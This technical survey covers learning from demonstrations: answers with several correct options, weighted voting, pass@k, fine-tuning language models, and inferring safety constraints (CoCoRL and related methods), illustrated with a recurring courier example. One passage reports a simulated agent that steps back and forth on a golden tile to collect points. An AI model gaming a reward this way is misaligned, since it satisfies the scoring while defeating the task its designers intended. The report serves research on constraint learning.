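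The machine has to start with a list of hypotheses, because otherwise an answer to one question would reveal nothing about any other. Much of the earlier work uses a list Π of possible demonstrators, each defined by how often it gives each answer. Joshi and colleagues instead use a list R of possible reward functions. In the simplest case, each reward function specifies which answers are correct, and the demonstrator may give any correct answer.

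Many different demonstrators can obey the same short list of rules. Suppose a courier works in ten neighbourhoods, and a rule allows three routes in each. Even if we count only couriers who pick evenly from some or all of the allowed routes, there are 7 possibilities per neighbourhood, so 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, different couriers obey the rule.

We can also start with a list of demonstrators and derive a list of rules. For each demonstrator, we write down the rule that accepts exactly the answers that demonstrator sometimes gives, so the list of rules is no longer than the list of demonstrators. If the real demonstrator is always right, a machine that obeys the corresponding rule will be right too. Joshi and colleagues conclude that, for demonstrators who are always right, assuming a short list of rules is strictly weaker than assuming a short list of demonstrators.

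### Where maximum likelihood fails

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to examples, selects the hypothesis that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. It works well when the list of possible demonstrators is short, because its error is roughly proportional to log|Π|/*m*, where |Π| is the length of the list and *m* is the number of examples.

Maximum likelihood can fail almost completely even with only two candidate rules. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. A strict rule accepts only 0, and a lenient rule accepts both. If the strict rule is true, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both rules. Consider a policy that answers 0 to every demonstrated question and 1 to every other question. The lenient rule allows this policy, and no policy has a higher likelihood, because it gives the demonstrated answers probability 1. With 100 demonstrations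 and 10,000 equally common questions, it is right at most 1 per cent of the time.

Maximum likelihood doesn't force the machine to choose this policy, because "always answer 0" has the same likelihood. But it also gives no reason to prefer "always answer 0", even though a person can easily see that 0 is correct whichever rule is true.

One way to repair maximum likelihood is to assume that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers, so that each rule predicts a definite distribution of answers. The machine then applies the size principle, which favors rules that allow fewer answers among those that fit the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues construct a case where this also goes wrong. Suppose a single question has 100 correct answers under one rule and 101 under another, and the two rules share only one answer. The rule with 101 answers is the true one, but the demonstrator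 always gives the shared answer. The machine therefore chooses the other rule, and 99 of the 100 answers that rule allows are wrong.

Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the shorter list and 1/101 under the longer one, so each one slightly favours the shorter list. After 1,000 demonstrations the odds are about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter list, which is the wrong rule. A machine that picks evenly from that list will be right 1 per cent of the time, although it could have been right every time by repeating what it saw. More data only make it more confident in the wrong rule, because the demonstrator isn't picking at random. It isn't unusual for a demonstrator to have a favourite answer, and the courier may well have one.

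### Acting well without settling on a rule

In both examples the machine fails because it relies on only one rule and then uses everything that rule allows. It could instead consider several rules and look for an answer acceptable under as many of them as possible.

Joshi and colleagues develop this idea in a setting where the machine answers each question and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator. Nobody tells the machine whether its own answer was correct, and if the demonstrator's answer is different, the machine's may still be correct. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes this kind of feedback from two more informative kinds, in which the machine either sees every correct answer or finds out whether it made a mistake, and defines a separate measure of difficulty for each.

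The simplest method is a majority vote. The machine discards every rule that a demonstration has contradicted and gives the answer that the most remaining rules accept. If some answer is acceptable under all of them, the machine chooses such an answer and can't be wrong. It can make a mistake only when no answer satisfies every remaining rule, and then whatever the demonstrator shows must contradict at least one of them, which the machine then discards. With |R| rules, the machine therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes.

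That guarantee is weak when the list is long. In ordinary classification, where each question has one correct answer, the majority vote makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. When a question has several correct answers, a rule that voted for the machine's wrong answer may also accept the demonstrator's answer, in which case it stays on the list. Joshi and colleagues construct lists of 2*d* rules on which the majority vote makes at least *d* − 1 mistakes.

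Their better method gives each rule a weight, starting at 1, and repeats the following steps.

1. Give the answer for which the accepting rules have the greatest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the machine's.
4. Leave the other weights alone.

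Suppose a delivery robot works in four neighbourhoods, each with a lawn and a path. The true rule is that paths are acceptable everywhere and lawns nowhere. The robot also has to consider four other rules. Each accepts every lawn but rejects the path in one neighbourhood, which is different for each rule. In each neighbourhood, the robot makes its delivery first, and then the courier makes one by the path. When the lawn and the path have equal support, the robot takes the lawn.

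| Neighbourhood | Votes for lawn and path | Majority vote takes | Weights for lawn and path | Weighted method takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 4 | lawn | 4 and 4 | lawn |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | lawn | 3 and 4 | path |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | lawn | 2 and 3 | path |
| 4 | 1 and 1 | lawn | 1 and 2 | path |

The majority vote is wrong in all four neighbourhoods, the maximum possible with five rules. The weighted method is wrong only in the first. It then discards the rule that rejected the path there and doubles the weight of the true rule, the only one that accepted the path and rejected the lawn. The other three rules accepted both and keep a weight of 1. In the second neighbourhood, the path has a total weight of 4, with 2 from the true rule and 1 from each of two others, which beats the lawn's 3.

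The robot doubles the weights of the rules under which it would have made a mistake, even though it doesn't know whether it made one. If one of those rules is true, the robot is then less likely to make a mistake again.

The total weight of the rules never rises above its starting value of |R|. Step 2 removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the machine's answer, and step 3 adds an amount equal to the weight of the rules that accept only the demonstrator's. The machine chose the answer with the most support, so it removes at least as much as it adds. Each mistake also doubles the weight of the true rule, which accepts the demonstrator's answer and rejects the machine's. After *M* mistakes the true rule has weight 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so *M* is at most log₂|R|. For a million rules, the guaranteed maximum falls from 999,999 mistakes to 19.

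Joshi and colleagues run the method once through the recorded demonstrations to obtain a machine that can answer new questions after training. For each new question, the machine picks a stage of that run at random and gives the answer the method would have given at that stage. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε grows as log|R|/ε. This number doesn't depend on how many answers exist or how many are correct. The guarantee also holds if the demonstrator has habits or favourite answers, or picks each answer in light of the earlier ones.

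If the demonstrator sometimes gives bad answers, a modified version of the method reduces weights without setting them to 0. The number of demonstrations it needs may then grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Its goal is only to do as well as the demonstrator.

The machine never needs to discover the true rule. Joshi and colleagues group their method with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, whose intermediate rewards needn't be good guesses either. Joshi and colleagues argue that the machine can behave acceptably in their setting even though it can't recover the reward from demonstrations alone.

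### How much one correct answer leaves out

The log|R| bound on mistakes is useful only if the list of rules is finite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the list is infinite, demonstrations can be far less useful than other kinds of feedback.

In one example, every question has the possible answers 1, 2 and 3. Under all but one of the hypotheses, 1 is correct for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, in a pattern that differs between hypotheses. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never answers 1, the demonstrations fit both kinds of hypothesis. For a new question, 1 is correct under the first kind but wrong under the remaining hypothesis, while 2 or 3 is correct under the remaining hypothesis but a blind guess under most of the others. More demonstrations don't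 help, but the machine could resolve the problem by proposing the answer 1 once and finding out whether it was correct.

Hanneke and colleagues prove a general condition for learning from demonstrations. If each question has at most ℓ correct answers, the machine must be able to learn both the rules on its list and the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of them. This is because a demonstrator may give only answers that several rules accept. The record then fits all of those rules equally well, so the machine has to find answers that satisfy all of them.

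Even when the condition holds, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of complete sets of correct answers grows only as 1/ε. With three correct answers and a target error of 1 per cent, that means a million demonstrations compared with a hundred complete sets, if we ignore constants and logarithms. These are the worst cases. Hanneke and colleagues note that some lists of the same complexity need no more demonstrations than complete sets.

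They also consider rules that vary in ways the machine can't observe. Suppose a courier has a red, a blue and a green route. On two days in three the red and blue routes are open, and on the other day only the green one is. If the courier picks evenly between red and blue when both are open, each colour appears on a third of the days. The record would look the same if red or blue were the route that opens alone. A machine given the pattern could choose a route that is open on two days in three, but one given only the record can do no better in the worst case than pick a colour at random, which succeeds on five days in nine. No number of demonstrations closes this gap of 1/9, even though the courier never broke a rule.

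### Offering several answers

Sometimes a machine can give several answers and succeed if at least one is good. Programmers, for instance, can run tests on several candidate programs and keep one that passes. Researchers call this criterion pass@k, where *k* is the number of answers. Joshi and colleagues show that, when the demonstrator is always correct, pass@k reduces the maximum number of mistakes from log₂|R| to logₖ₊₁|R|. For a million rules and three answers, that is at most 9 mistakes instead of 19.

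Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, find a larger benefit when the demonstrator isn't always right. Offering two answers instead of one reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. For a target of 1 percentage point below the demonstrator's performance (ε = 0.01), that means roughly 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

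Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers, *a* and *b*. Only one is correct, and the demonstrator gives it 52 per cent of the time. If a machine can offer only one answer, it has to determine which is slightly more common in the record. This takes many demonstrations, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. If the machine can offer both answers, it doesn't have to determine which is more common.

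Their method chooses the first answer much as Joshi and colleagues do, by the weight of the rules that accept it. Each later answer, up to *k* in total, is the one that satisfies the most weight among the rules not yet satisfied. When the demonstrator's answer satisfies a rule and none of the machine's answers do, that rule's weight is multiplied by 1 + *k*/4. When only the machine satisfies a rule, the rule's weight goes down by a quarter. No weight reaches 0, so one bad demonstration can't eliminate the true rule.

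Going beyond two answers brings a smaller gain. The part of the requirement that depends on the length of the list falls from log|R| to log|R|/log *k*, so going from 2 answers to 16 divides it by 4. Chakraborty and Ma show that this gain can disappear if a single policy has to match the demonstrator under every reward on the list and the target error is small compared with 1/*k*. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains in that case.

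All of this counts only the best of the *k* answers, so a person or program still has to identify it. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an unreliable checker would reduce the benefit. For tasks like the courier's, there may be no benefit, because a robot with one parcel can't try both the lawn and the path and keep the better delivery.

### Fine-tuning language models on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on prompts paired with good answers. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the example answers more probable. In the terms used earlier, this is behavioural cloning, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the act.

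The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so making the example more probable makes other answers less probable on the whole, including other correct ones. If a mathematician proves a theorem by induction, training will tend to push the model away from an equally good proof by contradiction. The procedure treats the absence of an answer as evidence against it. This makes sense if the demonstrator would sometimes have given that answer had it been good, but not if the demonstrator picked arbitrarily.

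Pushing the model away from one correct proof does no harm if it still gives another correct one. But the model is also learning the demonstrator's taste in methods and wording, which it doesn't need. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this waste with a task in which every answer to every question is correct, so a model needs no training to get full marks. But if the demonstrator has an arbitrary favourite answer to each of a practically endless supply of questions, no number of examples will let the model match those favourites on questions it hasn't seen.

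They conclude that fine-tuning should train the model to give a good answer rather than to reproduce the distribution of the demonstrator's answers. Likewise, on questions where people disagree, they would rather have the model explain the uncertainty in a single answer than imitate the spread of opinion in some population.

The argument about the objective is good, but it doesn't show that current fine-tuning works badly. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood fails on lists of two rules built for the purpose, and they report no experiments with language models. A model pretrained on a lot of text may also distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones fairly well before fine-tuning, so the choice between rules may rarely be as open as the one between the strict and the lenient rule. Joshi and colleagues ask how much this pretraining matters.

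Joshi and colleagues' method isn't yet a practical replacement. If the reward function is a neural network with *N* parameters of 32 bits each, there are up to 2^(32*N*) possible reward functions. The amount of data required is reasonable because the logarithm of that number is only 32*N*. But a direct implementation stores a separate weight for every reward function, which is infeasible even for a tiny network. Joshi and colleagues hope for workable approximations and leave open which list of reward functions to use.

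When a task has a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, the model can also learn what the examples leave out by proposing its own answers and having them checked. Hanneke and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible answers and a fixed limit on how many are correct, this right-or-wrong feedback is enough to learn everything that complete sets of correct answers would teach, though it may take more examples. A rejected proof can also show that the model treats too wide a range of answers as acceptable, which is evidence that Gold's learner never receives.

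## Methods that infer constraints, and the optimality they still assume

A learner who sees only acceptable behaviour can never rule out a permissible region that is too wide. Most researchers who work on constraint inference therefore construct the missing unacceptable examples. They assume they know the demonstrator's goal, look for better ways to achieve it, and treat any that the demonstrator didn't use as probably forbidden.

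If a courier in a hurry doesn't take the short cut across the lawn, an observer can infer that the lawn is off limits. This inference still assumes that the courier is a maximiser. An observer using IRL knows which routes are open and infers the reward, whereas an observer inferring constraints knows the reward and infers which routes are open. The inference about the lawn fails if the courier wasn't in a hurry, because the short cut was then no better than the route taken.

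### Labelling cheaper routes as unsafe

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use this argument in its simplest form. Their demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length. The observer knows this cost, how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and where each task starts and ends, but doesn't know the unsafe set, which is the same for every task. Any trajectory that meets the known conditions and costs less than the demonstration must enter the unsafe set, since otherwise the demonstrator would have used it.

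The courier has one lower-cost trajectory, but a car or a robot arm has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling. They start from one trajectory in the lower-cost set, pick a random direction in the space of trajectories, move a random distance that way without leaving the set, and repeat. Over many repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the set.

They then divide the space into cells and label each cell 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The labels along a demonstrated trajectory must add up to 0, and the labels along a trajectory that does better on the objective must add up to at least 1. An integer program, a search over whole-number values, finds labels that meet all these conditions.

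The condition on trajectories that outperform the demonstration is weak when they are long. Suppose the lawn route runs along a side street, across the lawn and down an alley. Knowing that the route is unsafe rules out only one of the eight ways to label the three stretches safe or unsafe, the one in which all three are safe. If the courier has used the side street and the alley on other errands, the lawn must be the unsafe stretch. Chou and colleagues get a similar effect by keeping most of a demonstration fixed and varying a short stretch, so that only a few cells could make the new trajectory unsafe.

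Usually several unsafe sets still fit. To find what they share, the observer marks one cell as safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, that cell must be unsafe. On the courier's streets, with each route treated as one cell, this test shows that the lawn is forbidden. It leaves the routes of length 7 and 9 undecided, because a courier in a hurry would have avoided them even if they were allowed.

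Chou and colleagues measure how much the lower-cost trajectories help on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe set. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The table gives the number that remain.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper trajectories as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

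The last three sets differ in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. No further demonstration can show which set is correct, because no task on this grid has a higher-reward path that goes through only one of them.

This argument also cannot prove that points deep inside a forbidden region are unsafe. Any path to the middle of the lawn has to cross its edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the courier avoids all such paths. Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator moves at most a distance Δx in each time step, the observer can prove points unsafe only if they lie within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. What the observer can learn also depends on the cost function. When the cost is path length, a courier who walks in a straight line past a flower bed reveals nothing about it, because no shorter path exists.

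Real demonstrators don't always find the lowest-cost safe path. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the lowest-cost safe path, for a known δ. The observer then labels a trajectory unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. The courier's route has length 6 and the lawn route has length 4, so the observer labels the lawn route unsafe only if 6/(1 + δ) is more than 4, or δ is below 0.5. If the courier might walk 50 per cent further than necessary, the observer learns nothing about the lawn from the three mornings.

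The observer can also assign each lower-cost trajectory a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues did this with demonstrations from people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory costing less than 90 per cent of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability steadily to 0 as the cost rose from 90 to 100 per cent. Their map of the unsafe area had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels were probably wrong.

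### Banning what the courier should have done

Scobee and Sastry assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator instead of one who stays within a fixed margin of the best. They start from Ziebart and colleagues' model, in which a path ζ with total reward R(ζ) has probability exp(R(ζ))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available paths.

Suppose the observer considers a constraint C that forbids some of these paths. If C forbids a demonstrated path, the demonstrations become impossible and the observer must reject C. Otherwise exp(R(ζ)) stays the same for every demonstrated path, and only Z shrinks. Let m(C) be the total probability that the model gave to the forbidden paths before the ban. The new Z is 1 − m(C) times the old one, so the probability of *N* demonstrations rises by a factor of

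(1 / (1 − m(C)))ᴺ.

The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the largest m(C) among those that exclude no demonstration. It rules out the most behaviour that the observer would have expected to see but didn't.

In the courier example, with a reward of −1 per unit of distance, a Boltzmann parameter of 1 and no bans, the lawn route has probability 0.84 and the route of length 6 has probability 0.11. Banning the lawn raises the probability of the route of length 6 to 0.71. If the courier takes that route every morning, the likelihood ratio in favour of the ban is about 6.2 after one morning and about 240 after three. Banning only the route of length 7, which has probability 0.04 with no bans, gives a ratio of 1.14 after three mornings.

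These figures depend on how strongly the observer thinks the courier prefers shorter routes. With a Boltzmann parameter of 0.25, the ratio for a lawn ban falls from 240 to about 5. At 0, all routes are equally attractive, and a ban on the lawn has no more support than a ban on any other unused route.

We can compare this courier with one who picks evenly among the acceptable routes. In both cases, the observer starts with equal belief in the eight regions that contain the route of length 6, then sees the three mornings. The table shows the resulting probability that each of the other routes is acceptable.

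| Route | Courier picks evenly | Courier prefers short walks |
|---|---|---|
| Length 4, across the lawn | 14% | 0.2% |
| Length 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Length 9 | 14% | 47% |

All three routes started at 50 per cent. Once the observer assumes the courier prefers short walks, the absence of walks across the lawn is strong evidence, while the absence of walks of length 9 is almost no evidence.

### Stopping before everything unseen is forbidden

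Once the lawn is off limits, the same rule still favours more bans. Also forbidding the route of length 7 raises the probability of the observed route from 0.71 to 0.95, and forbidding the route of length 9 raises it to 1. Over three mornings, the likelihood ratio for all three bans is about 680, compared with 240 for the lawn alone. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every combination of bans is a candidate, the maximum-likelihood choice is always to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do.

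To remedy this, they consider only small bans, each on a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the next ban would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the recorded behaviour. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and larger the further apart they are. A ban that excludes no demonstration reduces this divergence by −ln(1 − m), where *m* is the share of the remaining probability that the ban removes.

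| Next ban | Probability it removes | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn route | 0.84 | 1.83 |
| Route of length 7 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Route of length 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In their tests, Scobee and Sastry stop when the reduction is 0.1 or less. On the courier's streets, that threshold forbids the lawn and the route of length 7 but allows the route of length 9. These would be odd rules for anyone to have, and they arise because the courier was unlikely to walk 9 units even without a constraint. A threshold of 0.35 would forbid only the lawn, but we can't tell from three identical walks which threshold is right.

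Observing more of the same walks wouldn't help, because the reductions in the table are the same after one morning as after 300. Scobee and Sastry choose the divergence partly because a threshold on likelihood would have to change with the number of demonstrations. Observing a different route would help. If the courier takes the route of length 7 on the fourth morning, the observer can no longer forbid it, and the next candidate, the route of length 9, reduces the divergence by only 0.04. The method then stops, having banned only the lawn.

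An explicit prior over regions can serve the same purpose as the threshold. In the calculation with eight equally likely regions, the region containing only the route of length 6 is still the most probable after three mornings, but its probability is 38 per cent. An observer who keeps considering all eight regions doesn't have to commit to that one.

Adding bans one at a time can miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that two bans chosen this way remove at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best pair, and that longer lists remove at least about 63 per cent as much as the best list of the same length. This guarantee measures how well the bans account for the data and does not show that they are the rules the demonstrator followed.

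Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so few demonstrators would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

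They then applied the method to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, dividing the floor into one-foot squares. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the space. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that had no obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false squares.

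The "known" reward in this experiment came from IRL. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people crossing the space without the obstacle to infer how much people care about distance. The inference about the obstacle therefore rests on an earlier inference that treated the walkers as maximisers. This design is sensible when an observer can watch the same people before and after a change, but there is no "before" recording for a courier who has always faced the same rules.

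The method also requires every demonstration to satisfy the constraint. If the courier crosses the lawn on even one morning in 300, the observer can't infer a ban on crossing it. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement, but for now someone has to remove the violations from the record before inference starts.

### Constraints as a neural network

An observer can practically calculate how much probability each ban removes on a small grid, where the states can be listed. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but represent the constraint with a neural network, so that the method also works for continuous movements. The network gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step rules it out.

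Training alternates between two stages. First, a policy learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraint. Training then updates the network to score the demonstrator's steps higher and the policy's steps lower. If a robot courier keeps crossing the lawn and the human courier never does, the lawn's score falls until the robot stops crossing it. Steps that both couriers take receive opposite adjustments, which roughly cancel.

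To prevent over-restriction, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty whenever the network gives a trajectory a score below 1. The penalty favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Its strength depends on a fixed coefficient that someone has to choose, as with Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

In one test, a simulated agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a golden tile. An agent trained on the points alone steps back and forth on one tile and outscores the demonstrator, who drives round as intended. With the learned constraint, the agent drives round too. The learned "constraint" corrects for points that describe the task poorly, rather than capturing a rule that stopped the demonstrator from collecting more of them. The same mathematics therefore covers both a real prohibition and an error in the supposedly known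 reward.

Other tests used two simulated robots, one with 113 state dimensions. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the constraint barred them from going more than 3 units back. Anwar and colleagues' method matched the demonstrator's performance on both. An adaptation of a standard imitation method did equally well, but its constraints were too restrictive when Anwar and colleagues applied them to other robots. Matching the demonstrator on the original task is therefore poor evidence that the inferred constraints are correct.

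### Several tasks with the same limits

Kim, Swamy and colleagues trace over-restriction to a lack of variety in the demonstrations in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For example, someone who has only watched a person make toast has no reason to think that the plate cupboard may be used. If they also watch the person lay the table, they see that the cupboard is used and that no plates get broken in either task.

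The method is a game between two algorithms. The first proposes the constraint that the machine violates most relative to the demonstrator. The second finds the policy that earns the most known reward while violating that constraint no more than the demonstrator does. With a single task, the first algorithm can win by forbidding every state the demonstrator didn't visit, especially if the machine explores by occasionally trying everything.

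When there are several tasks, a candidate constraint must permit everything the demonstrator does in all of them. Suppose the courier wants to stay dry on rainy days and takes the route of length 9, which runs through an arcade. On market days the courier collects a second parcel on the way and takes the route of length 7. If the observer knows what the courier wanted each day, the observer can infer that both routes are permitted. The observer still has reason to suspect that the lawn is forbidden, because the courier avoids it even on days when only distance matters.

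Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require an optimal demonstrator. With enough rounds of the single-task game, at least one of the proposed constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint at most slightly more. The policy earns at least as much reward because the machine may incur as much cost as the demonstrator did, so the demonstrator's own policy is always among its options. It is nearly as safe because the true constraint is on the list of candidates, so if the machine violated that constraint much more than the demonstrator did, the search would have found a constraint that exposed the difference.

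Even with this guarantee, the inferred limits may not be real. Suppose no rule protects the lawn, and the courier takes the route of length 6 out of habit. The method can still forbid the lawn, since that is where the machine and the courier differ. The robot will then be as safe and as quick as the courier, as guaranteed, but it will walk 2 units further than necessary on every delivery.

To recover the true constraint itself, Kim and colleagues do need optimal demonstrators. In the case they analyse, the number of different demonstrated policies must equal the number of states times the number of actions, so a neighbourhood with 50 corners and 4 ways out of each would need 200 policies. Each demonstrator must also be one who would earn more reward without the constraint, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider this too strong a goal for realistic problems,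 because a machine needs to know the constraint only where it has some incentive to go.

They offer a statistical alternative in which tasks are random draws from a fixed source. For a list of |F| candidate constraints and tasks of *T* steps, a number of tasks on the order of

log(|F|/δ) · (2T)² / ε²

is enough to estimate how every candidate performs on average over all tasks, to within ε and with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks, whereas squaring the length of the list at most doubles the requirement. This is reassuring for an observer with many candidate rules, but it covers average performance on tasks from the same source and doesn't extend to an unusual one.

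### A safe region from safe demonstrations alone

The methods described so far require the observer to know the reward. This is often unrealistic. Car drivers, for example, differ in their destinations and preferred speeds, and nobody records either. A 2020 method by Chou and two co-authors allows some uncertainty about the reward, but it still requires full knowledge of how the environment works and assumes that each demonstration is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it.

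*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The method learns from demonstrators who share the same limits but may want quite different things. Its safety guarantee assumes only that each demonstrator stays within those limits. It does not infer that an option is forbidden because a demonstrator passed it up for a worse one.

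The guarantee needs one assumption about the limits, namely that every cost is a weighted sum of known features. If f(π) stands for the feature expectations of a policy π, and φ for the unknown weights of one of the costs, then the expected cost of π is φ·f(π), and π is safe when this is no more than the budget ξ. Now suppose π₁ and π₂ are both safe, and the feature expectations of a third policy π are a weighted average of theirs, with weight λ on π₁. Then

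φ·f(π) = λ φ·f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ·f(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ.

So π is also safe, whatever φ and ξ are. The same reasoning applies to any number of demonstrators and costs, so every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones (the set of all their weighted averages) stays within the true limits.

Suppose one courier takes the route of length 6 and another takes the route of length 9. With distance and lawn crossings as features, these routes are (6, 0) and (9, 0). The route of length 7 is (7, 0), which is two-thirds of (6, 0) plus one-third of (9, 0). If costs are linear in these two features, the route of length 7 is certainly acceptable, even though neither courier has used it. The observer can conclude this without knowing why the second courier takes such a long route.

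The lawn route, at (4, 1), lies outside the hull, so the machine will avoid it even though the observer hasn't shown it to be forbidden. CoCoRL avoids everything it can't certify, so it doesn't need examples of unacceptable behavior. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest region anyone can certify from the demonstrations without further assumptions, because the true limits might run exactly along its edges.

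A machine can use the hull by writing it as a list of linear limits. Here, distance must be at least 6 and at most 9, and lawn crossings must be 0. These limits define a constrained Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve for any new reward. The lower limit on distance has a strange result if someone opens a gate that creates a route of length 5 with no grass on it. The machine will not use that route, because no demonstrator has shown that so short a walk is acceptable.

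This method depends mainly on the choice of features. Suppose the route of length 7 passes a school where couriers must not go. If the features leave out schools, the observer will certify the route by mistake, because the real cost isn't a weighted sum of distance and lawn crossings. The observer could avoid such errors by making every street a separate feature, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The hull would then contain only policies that keep to streets some demonstrator has used. Coarser features let the machine do more that nobody has demonstrated, but more of what it does then depends on the features being right.

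The guarantee also assumes exact feature expectations, but an observer has only a finite number of recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many per demonstrator are enough to keep any excess over the budgets below ε with high probability. For 4 features, 4 limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, about 19,000 trajectories from each demonstrator are enough to keep the excess below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that a single trajectory is weak evidence about a limit that only has to hold on average.

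### Where optimality comes back

A safe region can still exclude the best permitted route. If the two couriers had taken the routes of length 7 and 9, the hull would have left out the route of length 6, and a robot programmed to minimize distance would have travelled 1 unit further than the rules require. Lindner and colleagues define regret as the difference between the best reward available within the true limits and the best within the hull.

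The proof that regret disappears as demonstrations accumulate relies on the assumptions that the demonstrators' rewards and the machine's new reward come from the same distribution, that all of them are linear in the features, and that each demonstrator is either exactly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. For exactly optimal demonstrators, the proof uses the shape of the safe region, which has flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear reward always has a best point at a corner, so an optimal demonstrator reveals one of the corners. Over time the observer sees every corner that matters to the rewards in the distribution.

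If the region has 10 corners, about 1,060 demonstrations are enough to ensure that a new task has at most a 5 per cent chance of any regret. The corresponding bound for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators exceeds 10¹⁸ demonstrations with 4 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a Boltzmann parameter of 1. It shows that regret eventually goes to zero, but doesn't guarantee this within a practical number of demonstrations.

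Optimality is also necessary for showing that something is forbidden. If the demonstrators didn't care what they did, any policy outside the hull might still be acceptable. But if each courier is optimal for their own linear reward, and neither is indifferent between their two routes, then the courier who chose the route of length 6 over the one of length 9 must like short walks and would have preferred a grass-free route of length 5 had it been allowed. By the same argument from the better option, such a route must be forbidden.

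The courier who takes the route of length 6 may simply dislike grass, and nobody can rule this out without knowing the reward. Chou and colleagues assume that the cost is path length, so they would conclude that the lawn is forbidden. Lindner and colleagues would neither certify nor exclude the lawn, even if the demonstrators never made a mistake.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the machine repeat what demonstrators have already done, which could leave it far from optimal on a new task. This description is fair when the features are fine-grained or the demonstrations few. From a single demonstration, CoCoRL can certify only policies with exactly the same feature expectations. Their own method avoids the problem by relying on known rewards and a sensible list of candidate constraints, but an observer may have neither.

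### CoCoRL on a grid and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three adaptations of IRL. The first inferred a reward for each demonstrator and averaged them. The second inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator and a penalty shared by all of them. The third was given the true rewards and inferred only the shared penalty. They also compared it with an idealised imitator, which kept a perfect copy of every demonstrated policy and chose the best one for each new task.

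Lindner and colleagues first tested each method on 100 random 10-by-10 grids, with 26 different numbers of demonstrations. Each grid had 20 goal cells, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and 4 constraints. CoCoRL's policies were always safe, and their reward approached the maximum possible for a safe policy. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even the one given the true rewards. This is consistent with the paper's proof that IRL can't guarantee safety in such problems.

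The second set of tests used a simulated four-way junction. The drivers had different destinations and preferred speeds but shared four limits. They could exceed the speed limit in at most 20 per cent of steps, be too close to another car in 20 per cent, leave the road in 10 per cent and be in a collision in 5 per cent. "Safe" here means staying within these limits, which would be lenient for a real road.

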